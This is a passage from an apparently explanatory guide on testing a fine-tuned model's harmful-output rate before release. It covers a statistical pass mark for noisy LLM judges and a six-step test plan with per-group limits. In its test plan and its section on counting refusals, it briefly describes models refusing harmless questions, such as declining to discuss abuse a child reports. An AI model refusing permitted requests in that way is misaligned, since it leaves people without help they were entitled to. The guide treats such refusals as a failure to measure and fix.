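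### A pass mark with a known risk

A release decision needs a pass mark as well as an estimate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, developed a test that limits the risk of passing an unsafe model. The developer first chooses the highest acceptable failure rate, α. A model exactly at this limit would have a flagged rate of

α′ = *f* + (*r* − *f*)α.

The pass mark has to be lower than this, because the sample might look better than the model really is and because *r* and *f* are themselves estimates. For a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit, it is

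α′ − 1.645 × √(α′(1 − α′) / *N* + α²*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*<sub>1</sub> + (1 − α)²*f*(1 − *f*) / *n*<sub>0</sub>).

The judge grades *N* answers, and people have labelled a separate set of *n*<sub>1</sub> toxic and *n*<sub>0</sub> acceptable answers. The pass mark is stricter when there are fewer human labels.

The table shows this for the judge that flagged 4% of answers, assuming 10,000 judged answers, 2,000 human-labelled answers and a limit of 5%.

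| Judge's recall | Estimated true rate | Pass mark for the flagged rate | Result at 4% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.9% | 4.6% | Pass |
| 20% | 11% | 2.3% | Fail |

Feng and colleagues derive a condition for when using a judge gives a safe model a better chance of passing than using the human labels alone. In this example, the judge with 70% recall does not meet the condition, so the developer would do better to use only the 2,000 human labels. A judge with 90% recall that wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable answers would help.

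Feng and colleagues tested the method on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot answers. With a good judge, it did better than human labels alone, but methods related to PPI++ usually did better still. Its main advantage is that it shows whether the judge's problem is low recall or wrong flags. The 5% risk is approximate, and less reliable when failures are very rare. The test also treats the human labels as correct, which is doubtful when people disagree about the content. If the developer chooses the judge using the same labels that measure its errors, the estimates will be too favourable.

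### A test plan for release

The developer should set the limits before seeing any results, save the model's complete answers and then run the tests in this order.

| Test | What to run | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Second classifier | A classifier with a different origin, on the same answers | Have people read the answers on which the two disagree |
| 2. Human ratings | A random sample, plus extra answers with high scores or disputed labels | Correct the measured rates, then fix the training labels |
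| 3. Group, language and age | Separate human ratings for each | Stop the release for any group above the limit |
| 4. Paired tests | Identical requests that differ only in a sign of group membership | Do not use the model for that kind of decision |
| 5. Needless refusals | Harmless questions about slurs, abuse, health and similar subjects | Add good answers to the training data and retrain |
| 6. Versions | A record of everything needed to repeat the tests | Repeat any test that nobody could reproduce |

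Classifiers from different companies may have been trained on labels from the same source. *GLiGuard*, for example, takes its safe and unsafe labels directly from WildGuard's training data, and GPT-4.1 added the categories of harm. It would therefore be a poor check on a dataset that WildGuard had filtered. Detoxify is a poor check on Perspective for the same reason. The developer should find out who labelled each classifier's training data, and under which policy.

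The human raters should not know which model wrote an answer. If the sample includes extra high-scoring answers, the developer has to weight the ratings, as in the earlier estimates of recall. The raters also need whole answers. Welbl and colleagues found that 20 tokens often gave too little context, and that cutting a text off mid-word could leave something that looked like an insult.

Results for each language should come from prompts written by its speakers. Tests involving child users should state the user's age in some prompts and only hint at it in others. Tests involving adults at risk should use whole conversations in which the signs of risk appear gradually. The paired tests should cover the decisions people will use the model for, in the format of the finished product.

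A classifier can help count refusals. GLiGuard has a separate label for them, which it learned from human annotations. People still have to decide which refusals were needless, and the developer should compare the rate with the one before fine-tuning. A refusal can itself be harmful, for instance if a child reports abuse and the model declines to discuss it.

The record should include the fine-tuned model's version, the prompts, the answers and the date of each score, as well as the classifier, policy, settings and raw scores needed to reproduce any label. If a classifier is available only as a service, the developer should rescore a fixed control set whenever they test a new model.

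A developer should not release a model if human raters confirm a rate of serious harm above the limit for any group the product is meant to serve, even if the average across all users is low. For example, if 90% of users write in English and get harmful answers 0.5% of the time, and 10% write in Arabic and get them 6% of the time, the overall rate is only about 1%. The developer could still release the model in English while fixing the Arabic version, provided the product actually keeps Arabic speakers from relying on it.

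The model should also fail the test if the sample is too small to show that its rate of serious harm is below the limit. If people read 100 answers for one group and find no serious harm, the true rate could still be 3%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 answers with no serious harm.
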